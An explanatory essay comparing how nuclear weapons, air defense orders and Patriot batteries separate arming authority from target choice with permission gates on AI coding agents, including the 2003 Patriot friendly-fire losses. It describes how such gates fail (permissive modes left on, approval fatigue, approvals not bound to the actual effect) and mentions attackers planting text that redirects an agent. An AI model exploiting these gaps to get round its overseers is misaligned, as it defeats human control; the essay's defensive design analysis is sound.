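# Separating the authority to arm a system from the choice of what it does, in weapons and AI agents

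## What does it mean to separate arming from choosing an action?

Some dangerous systems are designed so that whoever chooses an action cannot also unlock the power to carry it out. Nuclear forces and air defense units have worked this way for decades, and software companies now build a similar division into AI agents that run commands and change records for people.

The design separates *arming authority*, the power to put a system into a state in which it can carry out a dangerous class of action, from *action selection*, the choice of a particular target or act from those open to the system. A *gate* sits between the two and is a check that an action or class of actions must pass before it can take effect. Many gates work by setting a *mode*, a standing state of the system that determines which actions it may take without further approval.

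A bank's safe-deposit box is an everyday example of separating arming from choosing an action. A typical box has two locks, and a clerk turns the bank's key in one while the customer turns a second key in the other. The clerk makes it possible to open the box, but the customer decides what to take out, if anything. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) used these boxes to illustrate separation of privilege, the principle that once different people or programs hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Their other example was a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. Unlike the clerk and the customer, those two people do the same job.

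An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. The model itself only produces text. When that text contains a *tool call*, a request to use a tool, a surrounding program carries it out, so a gate can stand between the request and its effect. The gate can be a person or a *permission classifier*, a separate model that allows or blocks the agent's tool calls in place of a human approver.

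Suppose a company has a coding agent that may read any file in a project but has no password for the live customer database. To repair a damaged record, the agent needs an engineer to release a password that works for half an hour. The engineer holds the arming authority, but during that half hour the agent still chooses which record to change and how.

### A small model

A selector proposes an action a. Another party sets a mode m, which determines the set of permitted actions, P(m). The system carries out a only if a is in P(m).

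For the coding agent, P(locked) contains reading files, editing them and running tests. P(unlocked) contains all of those plus every command the database accepts. Someone who knows that the engineer chose "unlocked" still can't tell whether the agent will correct one record or delete a million, since both are in the set. The engineer can prevent an action but not cause one, and the agent can't enlarge the set, whatever it proposes. The arming party comes close to choosing the action only when P(m) contains a single act. This extreme case is called *per-action approval*, in which the arming party says yes or no to one proposed action just before the system carries it out.

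The engineer therefore has to judge the worst action in P(m), not the one the agent will probably take. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) includes a theorem that if the gate follows fixed rules, checks every action and is not itself a language model, no sequence of model outputs can bring about an action the gate denies. The paper describes this as a guarantee about authorization, not about the model's behavior. It rules out every action outside P(m), but the agent can still take any action inside it.

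Economists call this arrangement the delegation problem, which *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) traces to work by Holmström. A principal picks a set D of permitted decisions, and a better-informed agent then picks the decision it prefers from D. The principal tries to choose D so that the agent's picks give the principal the best results on average.

Sometimes restricting the set of permitted actions doesn't help. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, describe a policy maker who can keep the status quo, worth 0, or adopt a mild or an aggressive policy. One of the two policies suits the circumstances and is worth 1 to the policy maker, while the other is worth −3. Each is equally likely to be the suitable one, and only an advisor knows which it is. The advisor always values the aggressive policy at 2, the mild one at 1 and the status quo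 at 0. If the policy maker permits both policies, the advisor always picks the aggressive one, and the policy maker averages −1. Permitting only the mild one also averages −1. Alternatively, the policy maker can review proposals one at a time, after promising to approve every mild proposal and to veto half the aggressive ones at random. The advisor then expects 1 from either proposal, so has nothing to gain by misreporting. If the advisor reports honestly, the policy maker averages 3/4.

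So reviewing individual proposals can achieve something that limiting the set cannot. But even in this example, the policy maker vetoes half of the aggressive proposals that were right.

### What a gate can hold back

A gate can block a whole mode of operation. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the agent in plan mode ordinarily reads files and writes a plan but does not edit the source until the user approves that plan. That one approval then allows many separate edits.

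The authority to arm a system can exclude a class of targets. An air defense unit's *weapons control status* (hold, tight or free) is an order that sets which kinds of aircraft or missile the unit may fire on, and the crew still picks the individual target. A payment agent that may send money only to a fixed list of accounts has the same kind of limit.

Whoever has the authority to arm a system can hold back each individual act. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes this from deciding which tools an agent has. Giving an agent a refund tool makes refunds one of its available actions, but doesn't determine whether a particular refund, for a given amount and to a given account, is allowed. Checking the request's format can't determine this either, because an attacker's account number is as well formed as a customer's.

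A gate can also withhold the physical or technical ability to act. A *permissive action link* (PAL), a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon, prevents arming until someone enters the right code. Withholding the database password does the same for the coding agent. Without this kind of gate, a system can easily be able to do things it isn't permitted to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that is instructed to act as a research analyst but may still be able to construct a trading order and request its execution. The instruction steers the model's behavior without removing any of its abilities.

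It is easy to mistake blocking one way of producing an outcome for blocking the outcome itself. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 13 configurations of three coding agents. It used a fixed list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials, and examined which combinations of participants could bring about each one. One of the agents, OpenCode, has a planning configuration that blocks its ordinary file-editing tool but still lets it run commands, which can also edit files. OpenCode could produce the same 537 outcomes alone in its planning configuration as in its building configuration. Google's Gemini CLI has a planning mode that removes the ability to run commands, and in that mode the agent could produce only 76 of the outcomes alone.

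The a in P(m) therefore has to stand for an effect in the world. A rule that names a tool restricts an effect only if rules also cover every other tool that could produce that effect.

Chen and colleagues also measured how many participants each outcome requires, which is more relevant to separation. In their bank example, a case handler with no access to payments cannot compensate a client. A handler with direct access can do it alone, and if a separate reviewer is required, the payment takes two participants. OpenAI's Codex could reach nearly the same outcomes in its approval modes (597 of 599) as in its Full Access mode (all 599). But 279 outcomes needed a human or automatic reviewer under the approval modes, and none did under Full Access.

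### Separation by person, by mechanism and by time

Mechanisms can be separated as well as people, such as the bank clerk and the customer. Modern US nuclear weapons contain two independent switches, called stronglinks, that block the firing system. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, one switch opens only on a signal of human intent, which a person must enter and the weapon cannot store. The other opens only when the weapon follows its expected flight path. In software, *AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes a comparable division for AI agents. The agent proposes an action, a policy engine decides whether to issue a narrow permission for it, and a gateway verifies the permission immediately before passing the request on.

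Separation by time means that the act is a distinct step that comes after arming. Military engineers build this into the fuze, the device that sets off a munition. *MIL-HDBK-757, MILITARY HANDBOOK* (1994) divides a fuze's work into safety, arming and firing, where arming prepares the munition to function and firing sets it off at the right point. *MIL-STD-1316E* adds a step before arming, called "enabling", which removes or activates safety features so that arming can follow. In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force officer interviewed by Wiese compared enabling a Minuteman missile to cocking a single-action pistol. In that analogy, the crews' launch votes correspond to pulling the trigger.

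The pistol also shows the limits of separating arming from firing only in time. Because one person can do both, the extra step of cocking it protects against an accidental pull of the trigger but doesn't stop someone who means to shoot.

### The always/never problem

Any gate can fail by staying shut when it should open or by opening when it should stay shut. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, a release about the laboratory's documentary film of that name, US policymakers demanded after the Second World War that nuclear weapons always work if called upon and never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. An article in War on the Rocks explains that the two demands are in tension because deterrence is usually thought to depend on retaliation being certain, even after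 a surprise attack, while political control depends on nothing happening without a legitimate order.

A system violates the "always" requirement when a proper order calls for an act that is outside P(m) at that moment. It violates the "never" requirement when it carries out an act inside P(m) that nobody ordered. Widening P(m) makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely. A better gate can reduce both, but for a given gate somebody has to choose which failure to tolerate.

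Some designs help ensure both that weapons always launch when authorized and that they never launch otherwise. A Minuteman launch takes votes from two separate crews, Wiese reports, so one crew cannot launch alone. Several crews together can override a single crew that tries to block an authorized launch. Even so, the political scientist Scott Sagan concluded in 1993 that the military commands "have been asked to do the impossible", as quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. In the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (2014), Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and a critic of US practice, judges that control of the most destructive forces leaned "much more strongly toward always" for much of the Cold War and since.

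Coding agents raise a milder version of this problem. An agent that stops for permission at every step is safe but nearly useless for long jobs. Anthropic describes its permission modes as different tradeoffs between convenience and oversight.

### Safety devices and security devices

A safety device guards against accidents, while a security device guards against a determined person. The same lock may look like both, but it has to pass a different test for each role.

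The Department of Defense gives its safety requirements as probabilities. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. For an accident or other abnormal event, the limit before the enabling signals arrive is one in a million. Such probabilities make sense for fires and lightning. Engineers design the stronglink's signal as a pattern that does not occur in nature, so it would protect against lightning even if everyone knew it.

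Those odds mean much less against a person, who can look for the one-in-a-million path and take it on purpose. The Department of Defense therefore has a separate term, use control, for measures that allow authorized use and protect against deliberate unauthorized use. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same distinction for computers in 1975. They warned that it would be wrong to claim that the features many systems then had for catching users' mistakes provided any security.

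An instruction telling an agent to leave the database alone is a mistake-prevention feature in this sense, and it may work nearly every time. But agents read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, and Mellafe Zuvic's threat model assumes that an attacker can plant text in them that changes what the agent proposes. So a gate on an agent may have to withstand a determined person even when nobody doubts the agent.

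### Three ways to fail

Someone may leave the gate open by setting a permissive mode for one job, or for convenience, and never setting it back. P(m) then contains nearly everything, so the separation has little practical effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks. Some of those sessions presumably run on isolated machines, where an open gate poses little risk, but the figure does not show how many.

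A person asked to approve a system's actions may say yes to every request without judging any of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to *approval fatigue*, the drop in attention from approving many requests in a row. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that number alone is little evidence of inattention because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the requests are probably harmless. The approval gate adds only delay unless the approver says yes less often to dangerous requests.

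The act that follows may also differ from the one the person authorized. A Patriot air defense battery fired after an order only to get ready. Similarly, an engineer might approve a command that an agent describes as deleting old test records, when it would also delete the records of paying customers. The agent could not act without approval, and the engineer did exercise judgment, but about a different act from the one the command would carry out. Preventing this takes a *binding*, a technical tie that makes an approval valid only for the exact effect the person approved.

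## How do weapons-hold, weapons-tight and weapons-free orders work?

Commanders set an air defense unit's weapons control status before anyone knows which aircraft or missiles will appear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), known in the US forces as Joint Publication 3-01, defines three:

- *Weapons hold*, the most restrictive: units may fire only in self-defense or when proper higher authority orders it.
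- *Weapons tight*, the normal status: units may fire only on targets identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement.
- *Weapons free*, the least restrictive: units may fire on any target that nobody has positively identified as friendly, again within the rules of engagement.

The Joint Chiefs issued a newer edition in April 2023. The U.S. Air Force compared its own manual with that edition and updated it. The Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists several small changes but none to the three statuses.

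Each status is a mode in the sense of the small model above, and the sets of permitted actions are nested. Weapons-tight lets a crew shoot at everything it may shoot at under weapons-hold, and weapons-free permits everything that weapons-tight does.

The area air defense commander, the officer responsible for air defense across a whole theater, sets the status and can delegate that power to subordinates. Different statuses can apply at once to different weapons and blocks of airspace. A commander might declare weapons free around a key government building and weapons tight everywhere else, or set one status for aircraft and another for ballistic missiles. US forces generally pass the order by voice and text chat rather than over the data links that connect their systems, so someone at each unit has to hear or read it.

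Commanders also issue air defense warnings: white when an attack is improbable, yellow when it is probable, and red when it is imminent or under way. According to the Joint Chiefs, a change of warning should not automatically trigger any particular action, such as a move to weapons free when the warning turns red. The commander should then reconsider several things, including the weapons control status.

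### What the status leaves to others

*Rules of engagement* are the broader directives on when and within what limits US forces may start or continue fighting. The Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules, and commanders add others for particular missions. These rules can forbid a shot that the weapons control status alone would allow, such as one across an international border.

Identification is a separate job. Once sensors detect an object, the system gives it a *track*, a digital record that operators can follow and label. Positive identification uses evidence about the object itself, such as a coded transponder reply or a pilot's sighting. Procedural identification relies on whether an aircraft follows the airspace rules. Operators assume an aircraft is friendly if it follows them, and may assume it is hostile if it doesn't and nobody has positively identified it.

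Under weapons tight, a friendly pilot who has a broken transponder and strays out of a safe corridor can meet the criteria for "hostile", and the battery is then allowed to fire. Weapons tight is therefore only as strict as those criteria. Whoever approves them, normally the joint force commander, holds part of the arming authority, even if they never change the weapons control status.

Once a target has been identified, a headquarters with *commit authority* can have a unit prepare to engage it, for instance by moving a fighter into position or having a missile battery track and target an aircraft. Firing requires *engagement authority*, the power to decide whether to use weapons against a particular aircraft or missile. Even when one headquarters holds both, the Joint Chiefs treat the decision to fire as a separate one. A commander can delegate commit authority and keep engagement authority,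 so that a lower-level unit doesn't escalate a conflict by accident.

Different levels of command can also hold engagement authority for different targets. In the Joint Chiefs' example, short-range units decide for themselves whether to fire at drones and cruise missiles, and larger missile batteries decide whether to fire at ballistic missiles. The decision to fire at enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or higher. Ballistic missiles leave very little time to ask for permission, and an aircraft is much more likely to turn out to be carrying friendly forces or civilians.

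Finally, *fire control orders* cover fire at particular targets. "Engage" directs or authorizes a unit to fire at a target. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, to stop missiles in flight from hitting. "Hold fire" is easily confused with weapons hold, which is a standing status and doesn't cover missiles already in flight.

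### The exception for self-defense

A unit keeps its right to defend itself under every status. The Joint Chiefs describe self-defense as both a right and an obligation in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The force should be proportional, and if there is time, the unit should first try to calm the situation. Under weapons tight and weapons free, a unit directly threatened by a missile may normally shoot it down whether it is "friend or foe".

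It is less clear whom else a unit may defend. The Joint Chiefs allow it to defend other US forces nearby and anyone named in the rules for the mission. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory that is not binding doctrine, warns that self-defense "may or may not extend to defense of others" and refers commanders to the special instructions for each operation. The commander of a battery beside an allied field hospital, for example, would want to know before an attack whether the battery may defend the hospital.

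The self-defense exception weakens weapons hold by design. The crew under the order also judges whether an approaching aircraft has shown hostile intent, and a frightened crew may see intent where there is none. Commanders accept some risk of a mistaken shot because, without the exception, they would be ordering crews to hold fire while under attack.

### One aircraft, three statuses

Suppose a missile battery is guarding an air base, and its radar picks up an aircraft 60 kilometers away, flying toward the base. The aircraft doesn't answer the transponder signal and matches no known flight plan, but it hasn't done anything that would let the battery label it hostile. Nobody has ordered the battery to fire.

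| Status | What the crew must ask | May it fire at this aircraft? | Who suffers if the permission is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Is it attacking us, or has higher authority ordered us to fire? | Not yet | People at the base, if it is an attacker |
| Tight | Has someone identified it as hostile? | Not yet | People at the base, if it is an attacker |
| Free | Has someone positively identified it as friendly? | Yes, if the rules of engagement allow | The people in the aircraft, if it is friendly or civilian |

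Going from weapons tight to weapons free reverses the burden of proof, so a crew may now fire on an aircraft it cannot identify. The commander who declares weapons free accepts the risk to such aircraft in advance, on behalf of people who may not know that the order exists.

Hold and tight lead to the same result here, but they would differ if the battery identified the aircraft as an enemy reconnaissance plane that was only passing by. The crew could shoot it down under tight, but under hold they would have to wait for an order or a threat.

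### Who gets asked before each shot

The table applies when the battery may decide for itself whether to engage. Under *centralized control*, it has to request permission from a higher headquarters for every track it wants to engage, even under weapons free. This per-action approval is the normal arrangement for shooting at aircraft because it lowers the chance of hitting a friendly one.

Under *decentralized control*, the headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary, for example to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two batteries from firing at the same target. Batteries are then more likely to fire on hostile aircraft as soon as they come within range. But a mistaken shot goes ahead unless someone at headquarters notices in time.

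A battery that loses all communications goes into what the Joint Chiefs call autonomous operations. Here, "autonomous" means that the unit's commander, rather than a machine, takes full responsibility for firing, following the last status, rules and directives received. So if a cable is cut, a crew that had to ask about every shot can start firing without asking anyone. This arrangement favors "always" over "never", and it relies on having a trained officer with the battery.

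### Why commanders sometimes accept weaker identification

The Joint Chiefs let the commander balance confidence in an identification against the risk of getting it wrong. For example, if many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction, the commander may accept less certain identification, and more risk of friendly fire, to reduce the chance that any attacker gets through.

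The doctrine gives no formula, but a simple calculation shows the reasoning. Let p be the probability that an unidentified aircraft is hostile. Shooting down a friendly one would kill F people, and letting an attacker through would kill L. If a shot always hits, firing costs (1 − p)F lives on average and waiting costs pL. Firing costs fewer lives when

p > F / (F + L).

If a friendly aircraft has a crew of 2 and an ordinary bomb would kill 8 people at the base, the threshold is 2/10, or 20%. If the attacker might be carrying a weapon that would kill 1,998 people, the threshold is 2/2,000, or 0.1%.

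At 0.1%, a battery would fire at nearly everything it couldn't identify. In a sky full of friendly aircraft, most of what it shot down would be friendly. The calculation also assumes a decent estimate of p, which is hardest to get during a mass attack. I think this is a good reason to limit weapons free to particular areas and times.

### When a machine picks the target

As described so far, a person decides whether to fire under each status. But the Joint Chiefs note that some surface-to-air systems can detect and engage targets automatically when there are very many targets. Others, including Patriot batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system, can identify tracks automatically. Automatic identification is faster and saves work, but the Joint Chiefs warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or the accidental protection of an enemy.

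Weapons free gives a human crew permission to fire, but the crew can still wait if they notice, for example, that an unidentified aircraft is climbing slowly along an airline route. A machine set to engage automatically, as Patriot's automatic mode allows, fires at whatever meets its criteria unless someone stops it, so permission to fire becomes an instruction to fire. If an order was safe enough because crews used it sparingly, the same order can be much more dangerous when a machine carries it out.

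The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In a semi-autonomous system, an operator selects the targets or specific groups of targets. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also undergo realistic testing and finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't finish within those limits, they must stop or request further input.

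Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if they target only objects, such as incoming missiles. The directive also bars a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from choosing new targets when it loses communications. A human crew that loses communications, by contrast, gains authority, as described above.

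The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it bans no type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 update, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation.

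This policy is now under revision. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the danger that a rushed rewrite could pose to US troops and allies. He asked what protections there would be if the new rules shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026).

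CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the software linking sensors to weapons should itself count as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* instead favors tightening the existing categories, which people routinely mix up. I think CSIS has identified a real gap. If software draws up the list of targets and a person releases the weapons, the person holds the arming authority, but the software has done much of the action selection.

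Congress may write some of this into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel approved such rules, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would require human judgment and make some of the directive's testing rules law. But the bill doesn't define that judgment, so it would leave the hardest question about the directive unanswered.

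### Is a command given in advance enough?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can point out that commanders already decide in advance. A commander who declares weapons free in one valley for two hours has made a human decision about every aircraft that flies into it. On this view, activating an autonomous weapon with a fixed area, time limit and type of target is the same kind of decision, and a machine may follow its limits more reliably than a tired crew. Similar reasoning could support standing permissions for AI agents.

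The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, sees an important difference with autonomous weapons. Its 2021 position pointed out that the person who activates one doesn't choose or even know the specific target, or know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. The laws of war require people to distinguish fighters from civilians, to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and to call off an attack if the facts change. Each of these is hard to do without knowing the details of the strike. The Red Cross also objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software.

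Even so, the Red Cross would allow some autonomous weapons to fire without a human decision before every shot. It wants to ban those that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For all others, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, as well as human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off. A ship's automatic defense against incoming missiles could satisfy those conditions. Article 36, a British advocacy group, went further in 2013, calling for meaningful human control over "individual attacks".

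The effect of Article 36's demand depends on what counts as one attack. If each shot is an attack, the demand would rule out most automatic missile defense, since no one can approve twenty interceptions in a few seconds. If an attack is a whole engagement lasting several minutes, a commander who knows the place and the likely targets could meet the demand.

The case for a human decision on each attack is much stronger for weapons that target people than for missile defense. Few other things in the sky look like a ballistic missile, so a target description written in advance will rarely pick out the wrong object. But whether a person is a lawful target can depend on whether they are fighting, surrendering or wounded, and that can change in a moment.

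### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. They met in Geneva in November 2026 to consider what *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) had described as a possible basis for a future agreement. The meeting ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. The United States has also opposed binding rules.

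In November 2023 the Convention's member states told a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement and report to the 2026 conference. Three years later, that work has not produced an agreed limit on any weapon. Until 2028 at the earliest, the rules on who or what may select a target will remain mostly national ones like Directive 3000.09.

### Human control of nuclear use

Several governments have made a firmer promise about nuclear weapons. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule in both statements resembles a permanent weapons-hold order in air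 defense, but without the exception for self-defense.

The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself, so China could keep to it and still let software judge whether an attack was under way, leaving a president a few minutes to act on the software's conclusion. The joint paper's word "informing" also covers those earlier steps, though it leaves room to argue about which of them are critical. Neither promise is a treaty, and neither gives other countries a way to check compliance.

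## Why did a Patriot battery fire when told only to get ready?

On April 2, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army officer ordered Patriot air defense batteries to bring their launchers to ready. By the fullest published account, the officer wanted only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were set to fire automatically at anything their computers had classified as a ballistic missile, so one fired as soon as it had a launcher ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors destroyed a US Navy F-18 fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

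### Two modes and a launcher setting

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control station with a crew, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains. Its computers use each object's altitude, speed and path to label it as an aircraft or a particular kind of missile. The crew sees the label as an icon on a screen.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) call these arrangements management by consent and management by exception.

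Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorized Safeguard to engage, its computer controlled most of the battle. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more objects can be mistaken for a missile, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles. Intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to direct each step. The MIT slides give flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile and six to seven for another.

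A launcher can also be on standby or ready, whichever mode the battery is in. Leaving aside the operator's power to halt an engagement, the conditions for firing are

F = H and R and (A or C),

where H means that the system has classified a track as a hostile missile, R that a launcher is ready, A that the battery is in automatic mode, and C that an operator has consented to the shot. In semi-automatic mode A is false, so nothing launches without C. In automatic mode, C makes no difference.

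### The loss of a British Tornado

Early on March 23, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the object's transponder and got no reply. They fired and hit the Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

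US investigators found no negligence. They concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. A unit keeps the right to defend itself even under weapons hold, so when the computer wrongly classified the aircraft as a threat, the crew was permitted to shoot at it.

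The British inquiry found several contributing causes. Programmers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, rather than on those Iraq was known to have, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery.

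According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The difference matters in judging the crew, because a minute might have been long enough to ask the neighboring battery what it could see, while ten seconds is barely enough to read the screen.

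### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted another check before any further launch. Hawley reports that they had batteries put their launchers on standby but stay in automatic mode. The computers could keep detecting and classifying missiles at full speed, but no launcher could fire until somebody returned it to ready. This looks like a textbook example of the separation, since the machine still selected the action while people controlled the arming.

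On April 2, two F-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported one of them as an incoming missile, and the battalion's command center labeled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile, and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", according to a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

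The two batteries' agreement may have meant very little, because their reports may not have been independent. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries too close together had picked up one another's radar signals. If so, the same interference could have misled both batteries.

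The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command center, then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, turns on its own seeker as it nears its target. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F-18 instead.

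H and A were already true when the director gave the order, so the formula reduces to F = R. The decision to make a launcher ready was therefore also the decision to fire. The same order would only have prepared a semi-automatic battery, because its crew would still have had to consent to firing.

With the safe-deposit box and the coding agent's database, arming comes first and somebody then chooses what to do. In the Patriot battery, the computer had already chosen a target, and only the launcher setting kept it from firing. The tactical director thought of "ready" as a mode, but in effect it was per-action approval of the shot the computer had selected.

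The Washington Post reported that, in Central Command's summary, the command center instead ordered the launch of two missiles. Both versions may describe the same order, which Hawley calls "tantamount to an order to engage". Hawley's version is more detailed, and his team read documents from the official inquiries, but he had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992, so this explanation supported his own case. If the center did knowingly order a launch, the error was misidentifying the F-18, and the arming arrangement worked as intended.

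### Could the tactical director have stopped it?

According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry found that there was enough evidence at the time to terminate the engagement after launch, and recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley considers the finding hindsight bias and the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

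As the board said, automatic mode leaves people a veto, even after launch. But the tactical director apparently misjudged what the order would do, not whether to believe the track. An officer who thinks a missile is about to hit friendly troops has little reason to abort an interceptor because it launched sooner than expected. To use the veto, the director would have had to start doubting the track within seconds, despite reports from two batteries.

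The person doing the job can also be quite junior. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on the crews who defended Al Udeid air base against Iranian missiles. He asked listeners to imagine a tactical director who was a first lieutenant of 25 or 26.

For the same reason, a better gate might not have saved the F-18. If the system had required the director's explicit permission to fire at this track, the director might well have given it. But the director would at least have known that the decision was whether to fire, and making it would have taken time. In the Tornado's case, the British inquiry thought a delay would probably have been enough.

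### Training and trust

After the war, Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading inquiry documents, interviewing experts and watching crews train.

US Patriot units had fired in 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. With so few cases, that percentage is very imprecise. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

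The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, explained how a system that is rarely wrong could produce such a figure. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and with some 60 batteries in the field, Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, and the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million, there would be two false missiles alongside nine real ones, so 2 in 11 would be false. A crew could watch the software correctly label friendly aircraft for weeks and still have good reason to doubt it when it reported a missile.

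Hawley's team found that Patriot's culture emphasized reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but training did not cover this. Crews practiced fixed drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training.

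Hawley concludes more broadly that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. The crew still has a veto but doesn't know enough to tell when to use it. Better training would help, but Hawley doubts that it is enough, because people are bad at staying alert while they watch a machine that nearly always works. Approval fatigue is a related problem in software, although there a person must at least answer each request.

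The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success". Patriot batteries fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and none of those missiles caused damage or loss of life. The board blamed the friendly-fire incidents partly on Patriot's automatic operation and crews' trust in the software, and recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also blamed transponder identification that "performed very poorly" and weak links between air defense systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". More human control would do little about either problem, because an operator who has to approve each shot still needs a way to tell that the object on the screen is a friendly jet.

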